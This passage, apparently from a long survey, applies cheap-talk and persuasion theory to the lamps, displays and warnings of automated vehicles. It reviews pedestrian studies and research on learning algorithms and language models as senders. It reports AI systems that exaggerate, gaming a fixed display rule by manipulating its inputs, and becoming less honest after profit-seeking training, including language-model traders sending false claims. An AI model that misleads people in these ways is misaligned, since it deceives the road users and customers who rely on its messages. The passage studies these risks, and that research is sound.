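UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a separate proposal of the same date, specifies continuous light, dimmed only at night. It would also let a marker lamp share its housing with a turn signal, as long as the marker on that side goes out while the signal flashes. A cyclist beside a turning taxi would then lose the status message just as the taxi began to cross the cycle lane, though the turn signal probably matters more to them then.

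China's rules seem less settled. Tran and colleagues found a draft standard there, and Potter says only that the country is studying similar ideas for higher levels of automation.

None of these rules covers planned braking or urgency, where the Crawford-Sobel limit matters most. A regulator could in principle write rules for both, but the urgency rule would need a definition of urgency that an inspector could test.

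### When the rule binds only some of the time

A published rule can fail because someone overrides it, a component breaks or the software bypasses it. Elliot Lipnowski, Doron Ravid and Denis Shishkin modelled this in 2022. They restate the model in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), where the message follows the announced rule with probability χ, which measures the sender's credibility. Otherwise, the sender can send any message. The receiver can't tell which has happened.

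In the hazard example, a system that escapes the rule always warns. If χ is 0.9, this produces false warnings in 10% of safe cases even when the rule is truthful. Drivers tolerate false warnings in up to 21% of safe cases, so the operator can still write a rule that warns falsely in 12% of the safe cases where the system follows it. Drivers then slow on 25% of trips, as they would under full commitment.

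The operator can keep offsetting the system's interference by making the rule more truthful until χ falls to 15/19, or about 0.79, where the rule has to be completely truthful. Below that, even a completely truthful rule can't keep the share of false warnings low enough, so drivers ignore every warning, and the share of trips on which they slow drops abruptly from 25% to zero.

Rarer hazards require firmer commitment. If a hazard occurs on one trip in a hundred and drivers still slow only when its probability reaches 0.20, they will respond to a warning only if false warnings occur in no more than about 4% of safe cases, so χ has to be at least 0.96. If the hazard occurs on one trip in a thousand, χ has to be at least 0.996. Ice on a summer road or a person lying in a tunnel is that rare, so if a system departed from its rule even one time in a hundred, drivers could ignore its otherwise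 honest warnings.

These thresholds also assume that a driver who is exactly indifferent slows down. Lipnowski and colleagues observe that a sender able to commit to a rule might also be able to steer people towards the equilibrium it prefers, which would support this assumption, but that the argument is weaker when the commitment can fail. In the example, the assumption hardly matters while χ is well above the threshold, because the operator can warn in 21.0% of safe cases instead of 21.05%, and drivers then strictly prefer to slow down.

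### Software updates and learned rules

Wiring a lamp to a relay is expensive to reverse. But software controls most lamps and displays on a self-driving vehicle, and the company can replace that software overnight.

An update doesn't by itself turn a message into cheap talk, because a rule changed on Monday still can't depend on who is standing at the kerb on Tuesday. Whether road users know about the change matters more. Suppose the operator in the hazard example quietly raises false warnings from 21% of safe cases to all of them. Drivers who still believe the old rule will slow every time, which is what the operator wants.

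Drivers would take a while to notice the change. One warning in five is true under the old rule, and one in twenty under the new one. A driver who has seen twenty warnings, at most one of them true, still can't be sure the rule has changed, because the old rule would produce so few true warnings about 7% of the time. Drivers who foresee that the company will be tempted to change the rule will ignore the warnings from the beginning. A rule that nobody outside the company can inspect therefore has the same result as no rule, even if the software follows it perfectly.

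Type approval gives some protection. UN regulations generally require an authority to approve equipment before sale, and UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to check whether an update affects an approved system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the commitment rests more on the threat of a recall or a penalty. A public record of past accuracy could also support the commitment. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) cites a model by Best and Quigley in which a sender's current messages change such a record, which affects how much people believe the sender later.

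A neural network that chooses the messages is also a fixed rule once its training ends, since the same inputs lead to the same probabilities of each message. Whether it behaves like a committed sender depends on how the engineers trained it. If they kept the simulated drivers' responses constant, the network would learn to exploit whatever trust those drivers had. If they let the drivers relearn after each change to the network and scored it only on the results after that, training would search for the best rule, as a Bayesian persuader does. On the graded scale, the second procedure should favour honest reports. Real drivers would still have to know which procedure the company had used, and they can't tell from the network's weights. A short published rule for the display, kept separate from the network that drives, would be much easier to trust.

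### A fixed rule with inputs the system controls

Even if the operator fixes the rule honestly, the system may still control the facts that the rule refers to. Suppose the taxi firm programs the roof icon to light whenever the planner has decided to yield. A system whose objective favours keeping the pedestrian on the kerb can delay that decision until the last moment, which keeps the icon dark without breaking the rule. Brake lights have the same weakness, since human drivers sometimes tap the pedal just to make a tailgater back off.

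In such cases, it matters whether the system's aims differ from its operator's, even though the operator wrote the rule. If the system can manipulate the inputs in a tenth of encounters, χ is 0.9. If it can do so in every encounter, χ is zero and the message is cheap talk again, however strict the written rule is.

An outsider who can't check the inputs may still be able to count the messages. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study which rules are credible when people can observe only how often the sender uses each message. The sender can then swap messages between cases as long as the totals stay the same, so a rule is credible only if no such swap would benefit the sender.

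Reports of urgency can pass this test easily. Suppose the bias is 0.30 and two taxis have urgencies of 0.2 and 0.6. With honest reports, each misses its ideal by 0.3, for a total squared loss of 0.18. If the system swapped the two reports, the less urgent taxi would get 0.6, close to its ideal of 0.5, but the more urgent one would get 0.2, far from its ideal of 0.9, and the total loss would rise to 0.50. The system gains only by overstating urgency across its reports as a whole, which a count of the reports would reveal. A regulator who knew how urgency is distributed could therefore make exact reports credible at a bias where cheap talk conveys nothing. Getting that distribution right would be difficult, because it changes with traffic and weather, and the system could attribute an excess of urgent reports to unusual conditions.

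Counting a system's warnings does not keep them honest when the sender gains most from a response in the cases where the receiver gains least. Suppose a taxi wants to pull into the next lane, and a hazard warning makes the car there slow and open a gap. The gap is worth 3 to the taxi when the road ahead is clear but only 1 when a hazard blocks the lane anyway. The other car's driver benefits from slowing only when there is a hazard. The taxi would therefore move its warnings from hazards to clear roads without changing their number, and drivers would learn to ignore them. Lin and Liu proved that messages convey no information under such opposed incentives. They also give an example in which both sides prefer higher actions in higher states and full commitment would help the sender, yet no rule that passes their test serves the sender better than silence.

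Engineers can make manipulation harder by choosing inputs that the system can't change without changing how the car moves. A lamp that lights when the wheels have stopped is very hard to fake, but it comes on too late to help a pedestrian deciding whether to step out while the taxi is still 20 metres away. A rule based on brake pressure would give her an earlier message, but the system could trigger it by braking lightly.

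## What other road users know about the system's aims

Crawford and Sobel's limit assumes that everything about the situation except the fact being reported is common knowledge. This includes the size and direction of the sender's bias, how likely each fact is, what each signal means, and whether the receiver takes all of this into account. A pedestrian meeting a robotaxi for the first time may be wrong about any of these.

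### What a pedestrian would have to know

She cannot see the system's bias. A cautious system, which aims to make her allow extra time, and a hasty one, which aims to make her hurry, can both show "long gap". In the earlier crossing example, the same size of bias could make the hasty system's message worthless but still left the cautious system's message useful. She might guess that a taxi firm is always in a hurry, or remember a news story about robotaxis that brake for everyone, but these clues suggest opposite biases.

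The pedestrian also needs to know how likely each gap length is. In that example, "long gap" meant 8.5 seconds on average because every gap up to 10 seconds was equally likely. On a street where gaps are equally likely up to a maximum of 8 seconds, the same honest message means 7.5 seconds on average, so a pedestrian who learned the message on the first street would overestimate the gap by a second on average.

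Meanings also vary between vehicles. Green and turquoise can both show automated mode, while Colley and colleagues used cyan for yielding.

Finally, the theorem assumes that she works out how a biased system uses its messages, and that the system allows for her reasoning when it chooses them. But with only a second or two to decide, she is more likely to take the display at face value or ignore it, and either might serve her well.

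### When the operator does not know the bias

The taxi firm may know little more about the system's aims than she does. It knows how much room it would like other drivers to leave, but it may never have tested how far training moved the system from that preference, especially if it bought the system from a supplier.

Suppose the firm announces in good faith that its taxis have a bias of 0.10. Drivers then expect two messages that divide the scale of urgency at 0.3, and they leave 0.15 or 0.65 depending on which they receive. If the system's true bias is 0.30, it sends "high" whenever urgency is above 0.1. Drivers expect a typical error of 8.8 metres but get 13.3, only slightly better than the 14.4 they would get by ignoring the taxi. At a bias of 0.50, the system would always send "high", and drivers who trusted the announcement would have a typical error of 16.3 metres, which is worse than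 if they had ignored the messages.

### What an honest taxi can say when others are biased

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied uncertain bias in financial advice, where investors cannot tell whether an analyst's incentives match their own. They found that any such doubt makes full honesty impossible. Under certain conditions, an analyst with matching incentives can still credibly give bad news about a stock, but never good news.

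The same problem arises on the road if half the taxis have no bias, the rest have a bias of 0.30, and the driver behind cannot tell which kind is ahead. If the driver believed every report exactly, the biased taxis would exaggerate. None of them would claim very low urgency, because even a cruising taxi with this bias wants a response of 0.30. In one equilibrium, the taxis behave as follows.

- Unbiased taxis with an urgency below 0.22 report it exactly, and the driver believes them.
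- Unbiased taxis between 0.22 and 0.42 send "medium", as do biased taxis below 0.12. The driver leaves 0.22.
- All other taxis send "high", and the driver leaves 0.62.

An unbiased taxi that is about to brake at full force cannot distinguish itself from a biased taxi in a much less urgent situation. Uncertainty about bias therefore makes warnings least accurate when accuracy matters most. The typical error of a driver behind an unbiased taxi is 7.7 metres, but it would be zero if everyone knew the taxi was unbiased.

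Professional investors seem to discount good news in this way. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, predicted that investors would react more to bad news than to good, especially when they already suspected bias, and found support for this in a large database of earnings forecasts. Investors can look up an analyst's past forecasts and take time to think about them, which a pedestrian usually can't do with a vehicle's signals.

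### When announcing the bias conveys less

A regulator could require every operator to publish its system's bias, but Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many cases the sender and the receiver both do better without such a rule. Hiding the bias lets a more biased sender communicate more precisely, and it can do the same for a less biased sender if the possible biases point in different directions.

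Suppose half the taxis want 15 metres more room than the driver would leave, a bias of +0.30, and half want 15 metres less. If each taxi's bias were public, no message from any of them would be credible. If the driver can't tell the two kinds apart, "low" and "high" can both convey information. Taxis that want more room send "high" when their urgency is above 0.2, and those that want less send it only above 0.8. The driver leaves 0.34 after "low" and 0.66 after "high", and no taxi gains by switching messages. Some taxis exaggerate and others understate, so a driver who doesn't know which kind is ahead has no reason to adjust the message up or down. The taxis' expected loss also falls, from 0.173 to 0.090.

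The result changes when the possible biases are closer together. The table compares three pairs of equally likely biases. It uses one informative equilibrium for each case where the bias is hidden.

| Possible biases | Driver's typical error, bias announced | Bias hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | 10.2 m | 10.4 m |
| 0.10 or 0.30 | 11.9 m | 12.2 m |
| −0.30 or 0.30 | 14.4 m | 12.0 m |

In the middle row, hiding the bias helps the driver behind a taxi with a bias of 0.30 but hurts the driver behind one with a bias of 0.10. The harm, measured in squared error, is nearly twice the benefit. The bottom row is consistent with *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (Li, 2003), which shows that disclosing the bias never benefits either party when only its direction is unknown. In that model, the receiver does best when the two directions are about equally likely.

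Disclosing a sender's bias can do harm even when the sender can prove its claims. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who stays silent either because the facts are inconvenient or because they have no information. It finds that disclosing a small bias hurts the decision maker, who becomes too suspicious of silence.

In the earlier example of provable urgency, where one taxi in ten had a broken transmitter, disclosing the direction of a small bias slightly increases the driver's error. If the driver knows that a taxi's bias is +0.04, silence suggests low urgency, so the driver leaves too little room behind taxis with broken transmitters. The residual variance is 0.0086, compared with 0.0085 if the driver thinks +0.04 and −0.04 equally likely. With a bias of 0.30, disclosing its direction cuts the typical error from 10.7 metres to 6.9.

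These results are a reason to be careful with disclosure rules, but a weak argument for secrecy. When hiding the bias helps, the gain depends on how the possible biases are distributed. In the models, this distribution is common knowledge even though the bias is not, but a newcomer to a city with robotaxis knows neither the distribution nor the bias.

Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) showed in *Bayesian Bullshit* that receivers can also do better when they are unsure whether the sender is informed.

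### Listeners who take messages literally

Some road users may not reason about the system's motives. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) changes the Crawford-Sobel model so that a share α of receivers take every message as literally true. The rest understand how the sender uses its messages, and the sender cannot tell the two kinds apart.

Suppose the system overstates urgency by an amount e. Sceptical drivers subtract e and leave t, which is b less than the system wants. Credulous drivers leave t + e, which is e − b more than it wants. Claiming a little more would bring the sceptical drivers closer to the system's ideal and move the credulous ones further from it. With squared losses, these effects balance when

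(1 − α)b = α(e − b), or e = b/α

The system therefore exaggerates by the same amount at almost every level of urgency, and a sceptical driver can subtract that amount to find the exact level. As with lying costs, this fails near the top of the scale, where the most urgent taxis have to share one or a few messages.

The table shows the results at a bias of 0.04, which corresponds to 2 metres.

| Share of credulous drivers | Exaggeration | Typical error, sceptical driver | Typical error, credulous driver |
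|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.7 m | – |
| 10% | 20 m | 2.3 m | 17.1 m |
| 50% | 4 m | 0.4 m | 3.9 m |
| All | 2 m | – | 2.0 m |

The top row shows the 1982 limit. When some drivers are credulous, the messages convey far more than that to anyone who knows how to interpret them. But when only a tenth of drivers are credulous, those drivers do worse than the 14.4 metres they would get with no message. Ottaviani and Squintani note that people in laboratory versions of the game also inflate their messages, which convey more than the standard theory predicts.

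Exaggeration that makes drivers leave too much room behind a taxi is mostly harmless, but exaggeration that makes people leave too little would not be. Suppose a taxi's roof display shows pedestrians how many seconds they have to cross, on a scale of 0 to 10, and the system is designed to get them to allow 0.4 seconds less than they would choose. If a tenth of pedestrians believe whatever the display shows, it would show a gap of 2 seconds as 6. Sceptical adults would subtract 4, but a child who believed the display might walk out in front of the taxi.

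Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, showed that if the scale has no upper limit, sceptical receivers can learn the exact truth however few of them are credulous. In one version of their model, the sender addresses a crowd and cares only about its average response. The credulous receivers then overreact enough to give the sender exactly the average it wants.

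The operator's incentives depend on how sceptical listeners are. A firm gains by removing its system's bias if every listener is sceptical, but if listeners are credulous, it can gain from deceiving them and may prefer to keep the bias. Kartik and colleagues use this to explain why regulators might require banks to separate their analysts from their dealmakers. A city could similarly have reason to regulate a taxi firm's displays, even if the firm had tested and understood them thoroughly.

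Ottaviani and Squintani proved that every partition from the Crawford-Sobel model can survive when a small share of receivers are credulous. However, some of the beliefs this requires are odd. If a taxi made an unexpectedly low claim, sceptical drivers would have to conclude that it needed more room.

Kartik and colleagues point out that a sender will exaggerate if it believes the receivers might be credulous, even if they are not. This could matter for a trained system if its engineers got the simulated drivers wrong. Suppose the simulated drivers believed everything, so the system learned to overstate urgency by only 2 metres. A real driver who had read that robotaxis exaggerate by 20 metres would subtract 20 and leave 18 metres too little room.

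### Information sent and beliefs formed

A credulous driver and a sceptical driver can interpret the same message differently, so counting the credible messages doesn't show what a particular driver will believe. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. A taxi that overstates its urgency lies to both drivers but deceives only the credulous one.

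True messages can also mislead. A taxi may light its yielding icon for a person at the far kerb, and someone at the near kerb may think it is meant for her. An engineer can check the logs for whether the icon came on only when the taxi yielded, but has to observe or question pedestrians to learn what they took it to mean.

### The first experiments on over-trust

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, ran what they believed was the first experiment on over-trust in vehicle displays. Eighteen people each tried twelve times to cross a virtual street, where a banknote lay in the road to tempt them. The approaching car showed a green figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not. The researchers had explained both symbols.

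The display was wrong on the ninth attempt for nine of the participants. Some saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, and others saw a green figure on a car that drove on. All nine waited, and their ratings of safety and trust fell sharply, then recovered on the next attempt. Everyone followed the display whenever it was right.

Nobody stepped in front of the car that showed a green figure but drove on, so people were not following the display blindly. But those who faced a stationary car with a yellow hand stayed on the kerb, which suggests they gave the display more weight than the car's motion. Afterwards, only two of the nine said the car had behaved unexpectedly. Four or five people saw each kind of error, too few to give much idea of how common any of these reactions would be.

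In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested 60 people in a simulator that projects a street around the participant, who can walk into it. A car with a pulsing white light band approached at 30 miles an hour. The band came on in 18 of the first 36 trials, and the car yielded in each of those 18. In the 37th trial, the band came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the crossing less than three seconds later.

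About 35% of participants walked onto the road, and some went far enough for the car to hit them. This figure excludes a few people who had often walked in front of cars that were not yielding. Trust fell to around 2 on a ten-point scale, then rose again as soon as the signal was right.

The researchers repeated the false signal in the 50th and last trial. For half the participants, the band had normally come on a second before the car began to brake, and for the rest a second after. They expected the early signal to make people more careless. Both groups did about equally badly at the first false signal, but at the second, nobody in the early group stepped out, while some in the late group did. The researchers suggest that the early group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, whereas the late signal left little time to learn this.

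The experiment shows that a short run of true messages can make people act on a message before they check it, even when checking is easy. The Crawford-Sobel model leaves this effect out. The false signal that followed 18 true ones was not cheap talk in the model's sense, because the band had no aims.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried giving pedestrians more than a yes or no. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, had 26 people cross a virtual street at night in front of a car that projected a green crosswalk. In two of the four conditions, the car also displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, it showed its confidence through its motion. It slowed, sped up a little and then stopped, moving more jerkily when confidence was low. The researchers did not explain any of these signals beforehand.

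People trusted the car more and felt safer with the numbers than with the uneven motion. They also trusted it more and felt safer when its confidence was high than when it was low. But they disagreed about what the numbers meant. In interviews, seven described them as the car's confidence, six as its accuracy in detecting a person, and four as its battery level. One participant would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another said even 95% felt unsafe.

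The researchers chose the percentages themselves, and the car stopped every time, so a reading of 20% indicated no more risk than one of 90%. The higher trust doesn't show that participants judged the risk more accurately. On average, the car seemed more certain to participants when it displayed 20% than when it conveyed high or low confidence through its motion, perhaps because it braked smoothly whenever it showed a number.

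A system's stated confidence is also among the hardest messages for a pedestrian to check, so the company has some freedom in what to show. *Reputational Cheap Talk with Misunderstanding* describes an equilibrium in which a sender who wants to seem accurate to listeners who may misunderstand privately discloses only its least noisy information. A firm with similar concerns might display its confidence when it is 90% and leave the screen blank when it is 20%.

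Colley and colleagues also left the signal, a light band, unexplained in their study of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Average trust rose from 2.97 out of 5 without the band to 3.72 with it, and ratings of how understandable the car was rose from 3.11 to 3.93. Participants who looked at the car for longer did not report understanding it any better. With the band, drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later. The car always yielded, so the experiment did not test misplaced trust.

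True messages can also be hard to use when several vehicles signal at once. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 people in a virtual campus where small vehicles projected their intended paths onto the ground, up to three seconds ahead. People felt safer and found walking less demanding than when the vehicles projected nothing. But when there were several vehicles, seven people had trouble telling which were slowing or stopping, and nine reported less trust when vehicles changed their behaviour.

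They also disagreed about what a projected path meant. Eight felt that pedestrians should have priority and that the paths intruded on their space, while six thought that neither side had absolute priority and saw giving way as a courtesy. The path was meant to show where the vehicle planned to drive, but some people seem to have taken it as a claim to the space.

### Whether experience will solve the problem

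Optimists can reply that most of this confusion is temporary. People have to learn what a red light means too, and Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people learned the meaning of an unfamiliar light signal within a few trials. Their own participants crossed sooner as the experiment went on, and many stopped trusting the light blindly after one bad experience. On this view, a few months of sharing the road with robotaxis would teach people most of what the theory assumes they know.

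This is convincing for what a signal means, as long as that meaning stays the same. Holländer and colleagues warned that different displays on different vehicles could make a street much harder to understand, and called for a common design language. Colour is already a problem, since someone who had learned that cyan means "I am yielding" would misread the marker lamps in the proposed US rule.

Rare failures take much longer to discover through experience. Someone who has seen 18 honest signals and no false ones has little evidence about whether one in a hundred is false. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand are false, she would need to see about 3,000 honest signals in a row. At two a day, that would take about four years, and if the company replaced the software during that time, her earlier observations would be little evidence about the new version.

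The system's bias is even harder to learn, because people often don't find out the truth. A driver who leaves a 40-metre gap behind a taxi that then turns off the road never learns how urgent the taxi's situation was. Even a pedestrian who sees a taxi signal that it will stop and then keep going can't tell whether the system is biased towards going first or misjudged the ice. In the left-turn experiment, drivers who knew they might be deceived mostly became slower and more distrustful.

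In Ottaviani and Squintani's model, educating credulous receivers makes the system exaggerate more and reduces the information it conveys. If the share of credulous drivers fell from 50% to 10%, the exaggeration in the example would grow from 4 metres to 20. A deployed system would keep its old exaggeration until engineers retrained it on the more sceptical public. After retraining, drivers who had correctly learned to subtract 4 metres would leave 16 metres too much, and those who still took the messages literally would leave 20 metres too much. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore favour reducing the sender's bias over teaching people to distrust it, since a smaller bias makes the messages more informative whether or not the public has learned to discount them.

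## How trained senders behave in cheap-talk games

Crawford and Sobel's theorem describes equilibrium play, which a real sender may never reach, and people in laboratory experiments tend not to. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) found that senders conveyed less as their aims diverged from the receiver's, as the theory predicts, but consistently more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they should have.

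One explanation is that people start from the truth and reason only a step or two beyond it. A sender who expects the receiver to take a message literally adds the bias to the truth. A receiver who expects this subtracts the bias, a sender who expects the subtraction adds the bias twice, and so on. If both stop early, the messages stay far more informative than in equilibrium. Whether a trained system also stops early depends on how engineers train it.

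### Two algorithms that learn together

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, play the game with each other. The fact takes one of six values from 0 to 1. The sender has six messages, which mean nothing at the start, and the receiver has eleven possible actions. The sender estimates the reward from each message for each fact, and the receiver estimates the reward from each action after each message. Both usually pick the option with the highest estimate but sometimes try another, which they do less often over time. After every round, each algorithm moves the estimate it just used a tenth of the way towards the reward it received.

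Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. The paired algorithms typically settled within a million rounds, mostly in or very close to an equilibrium. Neither had any information about the other's aims, so they did not need the common knowledge that the theorem assumes.

The messages conveyed less information as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached either the best equilibrium or the second best. At a bias of 0.175, the best equilibrium separates the two lowest values from the other four, and the second best separates only the lowest value from the rest. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game.

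When the bias was below 0.1, the learners did worse than they could have. With only six values, exact honesty is an equilibrium up to that bias because even the smallest possible lie would overshoot what the sender wants. The pairs reached exact honesty only when the bias was almost zero, and settled on less informative equilibria as it grew. Longer experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that such learners resemble people, citing Cai and Wang for the claim that people slightly under-communicate. But Cai and Wang reported the opposite, so the resemblance is doubtful.

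When low values were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes ended up worse off than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender gained. This variant matters for traffic because low urgency is presumably more common than high urgency on most roads. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for the result, but they suspect that it arises because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

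### A receiver that adapts at once

The outcome changes if the receiver learns much faster than the sender. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a similar learning sender facing a receiver that always responds optimally to the sender's current strategy. They proved that this sender never settles on a Crawford-Sobel equilibrium once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring values of the fact.

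In their simulations, with 21 values and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender kept changing which message it used for each value. The highest values shared a message, while those below a threshold had nearly separate ones. In the street example, a taxi with an urgency of 0.30 learns that the message for 0.35 gets it more room and starts to use it, while the taxi at 0.35 does the same with the next message up. Eventually taxis send the lowest message only in random experiments, so the driver treats it as uninformative and leaves about 0.5. That makes it attractive to taxis in the middle of the range, and the cycle continues.

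A driver who kept up with these changes would learn more than in the best equilibrium, and both sides did better than in it. This exception to the 1982 limit requires a receiver that can follow a code that never stops changing. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who lagged behind the sender would learn less, and that communication might even collapse into babbling, because the sender would be correcting for responses that had already changed.

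The receiver's speed may not be the only reason the two studies disagree. The sender in the 2026 study never entirely stops experimenting, whereas experimentation in Condorelli and Furlan's study declines to zero.

### Eight language models as senders

These algorithms learned by playing the game. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) instead gave the sender's role to eight large language models that companies had already trained for general use. Each prompt stated the fact to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The models got no feedback and played each round separately. The receiver was a statistical procedure that used the logged messages to estimate the average value of the fact behind each kind of message.

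The researchers registered in advance a plan for four models and 12,000 messages. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and further tests, for a total of 39,569 messages. They measured how much a message narrowed down which of 20 equal slices of the scale contained the fact. A score of 1 means the message identified the slice, and 0 means it revealed nothing.

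| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Score of the best equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages cover seven models and exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Scores fell as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but stayed 1.8 to 4.5 times as high as in the best equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

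The score exaggerates the gap somewhat. At a bias of 0.04, the best equilibrium scores only 0.33 although it removes 84% of the driver's squared error. The gap is still large in metres. On the earlier scale of 10 to 60 metres, the median results imply a typical error of about 0.3 metres at that bias, compared with 5.7 metres in the best equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, the errors are about 2 metres and 9.4 metres.

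### The truth plus the bias

The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the street example, a taxi with an urgency of 0.30 and a bias of 0.04 would report 0.34. A driver who knew this would subtract 0.04 and leave the right amount of room.

These reports are informative but not honest. Almost every one is literally false, and a driver who believed it would leave exactly the room the system wanted. This behavior is the first step in the reasoning described above, and the model of credulous receivers predicts it when all listeners believe everything the sender says.

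Overstating by 0.04 is not an equilibrium. Once the driver subtracts 0.04, a taxi at 0.30 can get its ideal response, 0.34, by claiming 0.38. The language models could not find this out because they never learned how the receiver had responded.

The test also differs from cheap talk in a way that favours revealing the truth. The statistical receiver learned each model's habits from all its messages, so a model gained nothing by exaggerating consistently. A sender loses less by revealing everything to such a receiver than by using the equilibrium intervals, as it would under a rule fixed in advance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness would not have benefited the models in their test, so the results do not show what the models would do when vagueness is beneficial.

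### When the models knew the number of intervals

To check whether the models could have played the equilibrium, the researchers told them that it divides the scale into intervals, and how many. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated a correct interval.

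At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed two boundaries at 0.180 and 0.512, close to the equilibrium values of 0.18 and 0.51. The equilibrium also has a third boundary at 0.01, which the analysis did not detect because only about two of the 200 test values fell below it.

The models could have remembered the formula instead of working it out. To check, the researchers told them to use two more intervals than the correct number, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 often replied with labels such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success may have come from following instructions.

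Knowing the right number increased the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, as the comparison of losses would suggest. The reasoning models correctly identified both sides' preferred actions in 41 of 45 questions about the game, yet none adopted the equilibrium without the hint. Misunderstanding the payoffs therefore does not explain their informative messages.

### The decoding error

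The researchers nearly published the opposite conclusion about the models' abilities. Their original receiver took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the facts. This worked while the models sent bare numbers. But after the hint, some messages named an interval by its position and others by its endpoints. The receiver treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, as if both were on the same scale.

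At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the analysis found only two intervals and a score of 0.17. The researchers then decoded each type of message separately, which raised the count to six and the score to 0.54. They also searched the message text directly for correct intervals, which requires no fitted receiver. As a second correction, they rescaled the counting method's penalty for each extra interval, which had been so large that the method could never find more than two.

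Researchers could make the same mistake with a vehicle's display. A low score may mean that the system revealed little, or that their receiver could not read what it revealed. Like the faulty decoder, a pedestrian who does not know the code will learn little even from a fully informative display.

### Language models that trade with each other

Other experiments put language models in settings where they might gain by misleading someone. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of models bargain over everyday goods, with one or both sides unaware of the other's price limit. Another language model, which could see both limits, rated the honesty of the informed side from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 1 meant making misleading but technically true statements. When only one side was informed, all five models averaged between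 1.0 and 1.3 in the informed role.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible from its deals, with no separate reward for deception. Training it as the buyer lowered its honesty by 0.35 points, and training it as the seller lowered it by up to 0.72. It made better deals in both roles. In one version, the trained seller's average price exceeded what the goods were worth to the buyer.

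This is the most direct evidence here that further training can make messages less truthful, but only one small model received the training, and a rating of honesty does not measure how much a listener could infer. The offers were also part of the deal, so they were not cheap talk. When the researchers trained both sides together, the messages stayed bland and the harm came mainly from the offers.

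Models can mislead each other without such training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), an automated classifier judged 12.6% of 2,583 emails between language-model traders to be misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. The experiment was not set up to provoke such emails. Traders were more likely to send them when stock was low or when they had received one. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send them.

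*Verification Required* (2026) found that a language-model receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic as the information it received became less credible. When the rules required disclosures to be true, the sender mostly stopped inventing facts and began leaving out unfavourable ones.

Models disclosed nearly everything in the eight-model test, so these results suggest that disclosure depends heavily on the setting. A model that reports a number plus its bias in an abstract game may still mislead a customer about a price.

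### From these games to a taxi

Condorelli and Furlan's result is most relevant to a planner that learns what to display while simulated road users learn how to respond. Even if no one programmed it to be vague, such a system could approach the equilibrium limit on how much its displays tell road users.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches ideas from game theory to their counterparts in reinforcement learning. It pairs a partition equilibrium with a coarse communication protocol, and babbling with a channel that the agents ignore. An engineer might mistake a display that falls out of use during training for a fault in the learning algorithm, but a better algorithm would not fix it if the system's bias is 0.30.

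The learned code could also be useless to real people. The messages in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations started with no meaning, so the researchers had to relabel them to compare runs. Two taxi fleets trained separately could use the same blue light to mean opposite things. Calvano and colleagues found a possible remedy. In their simulations, the sender adopted the natural meanings of messages if it faced a small penalty for departing from them, or if some receivers took messages literally.

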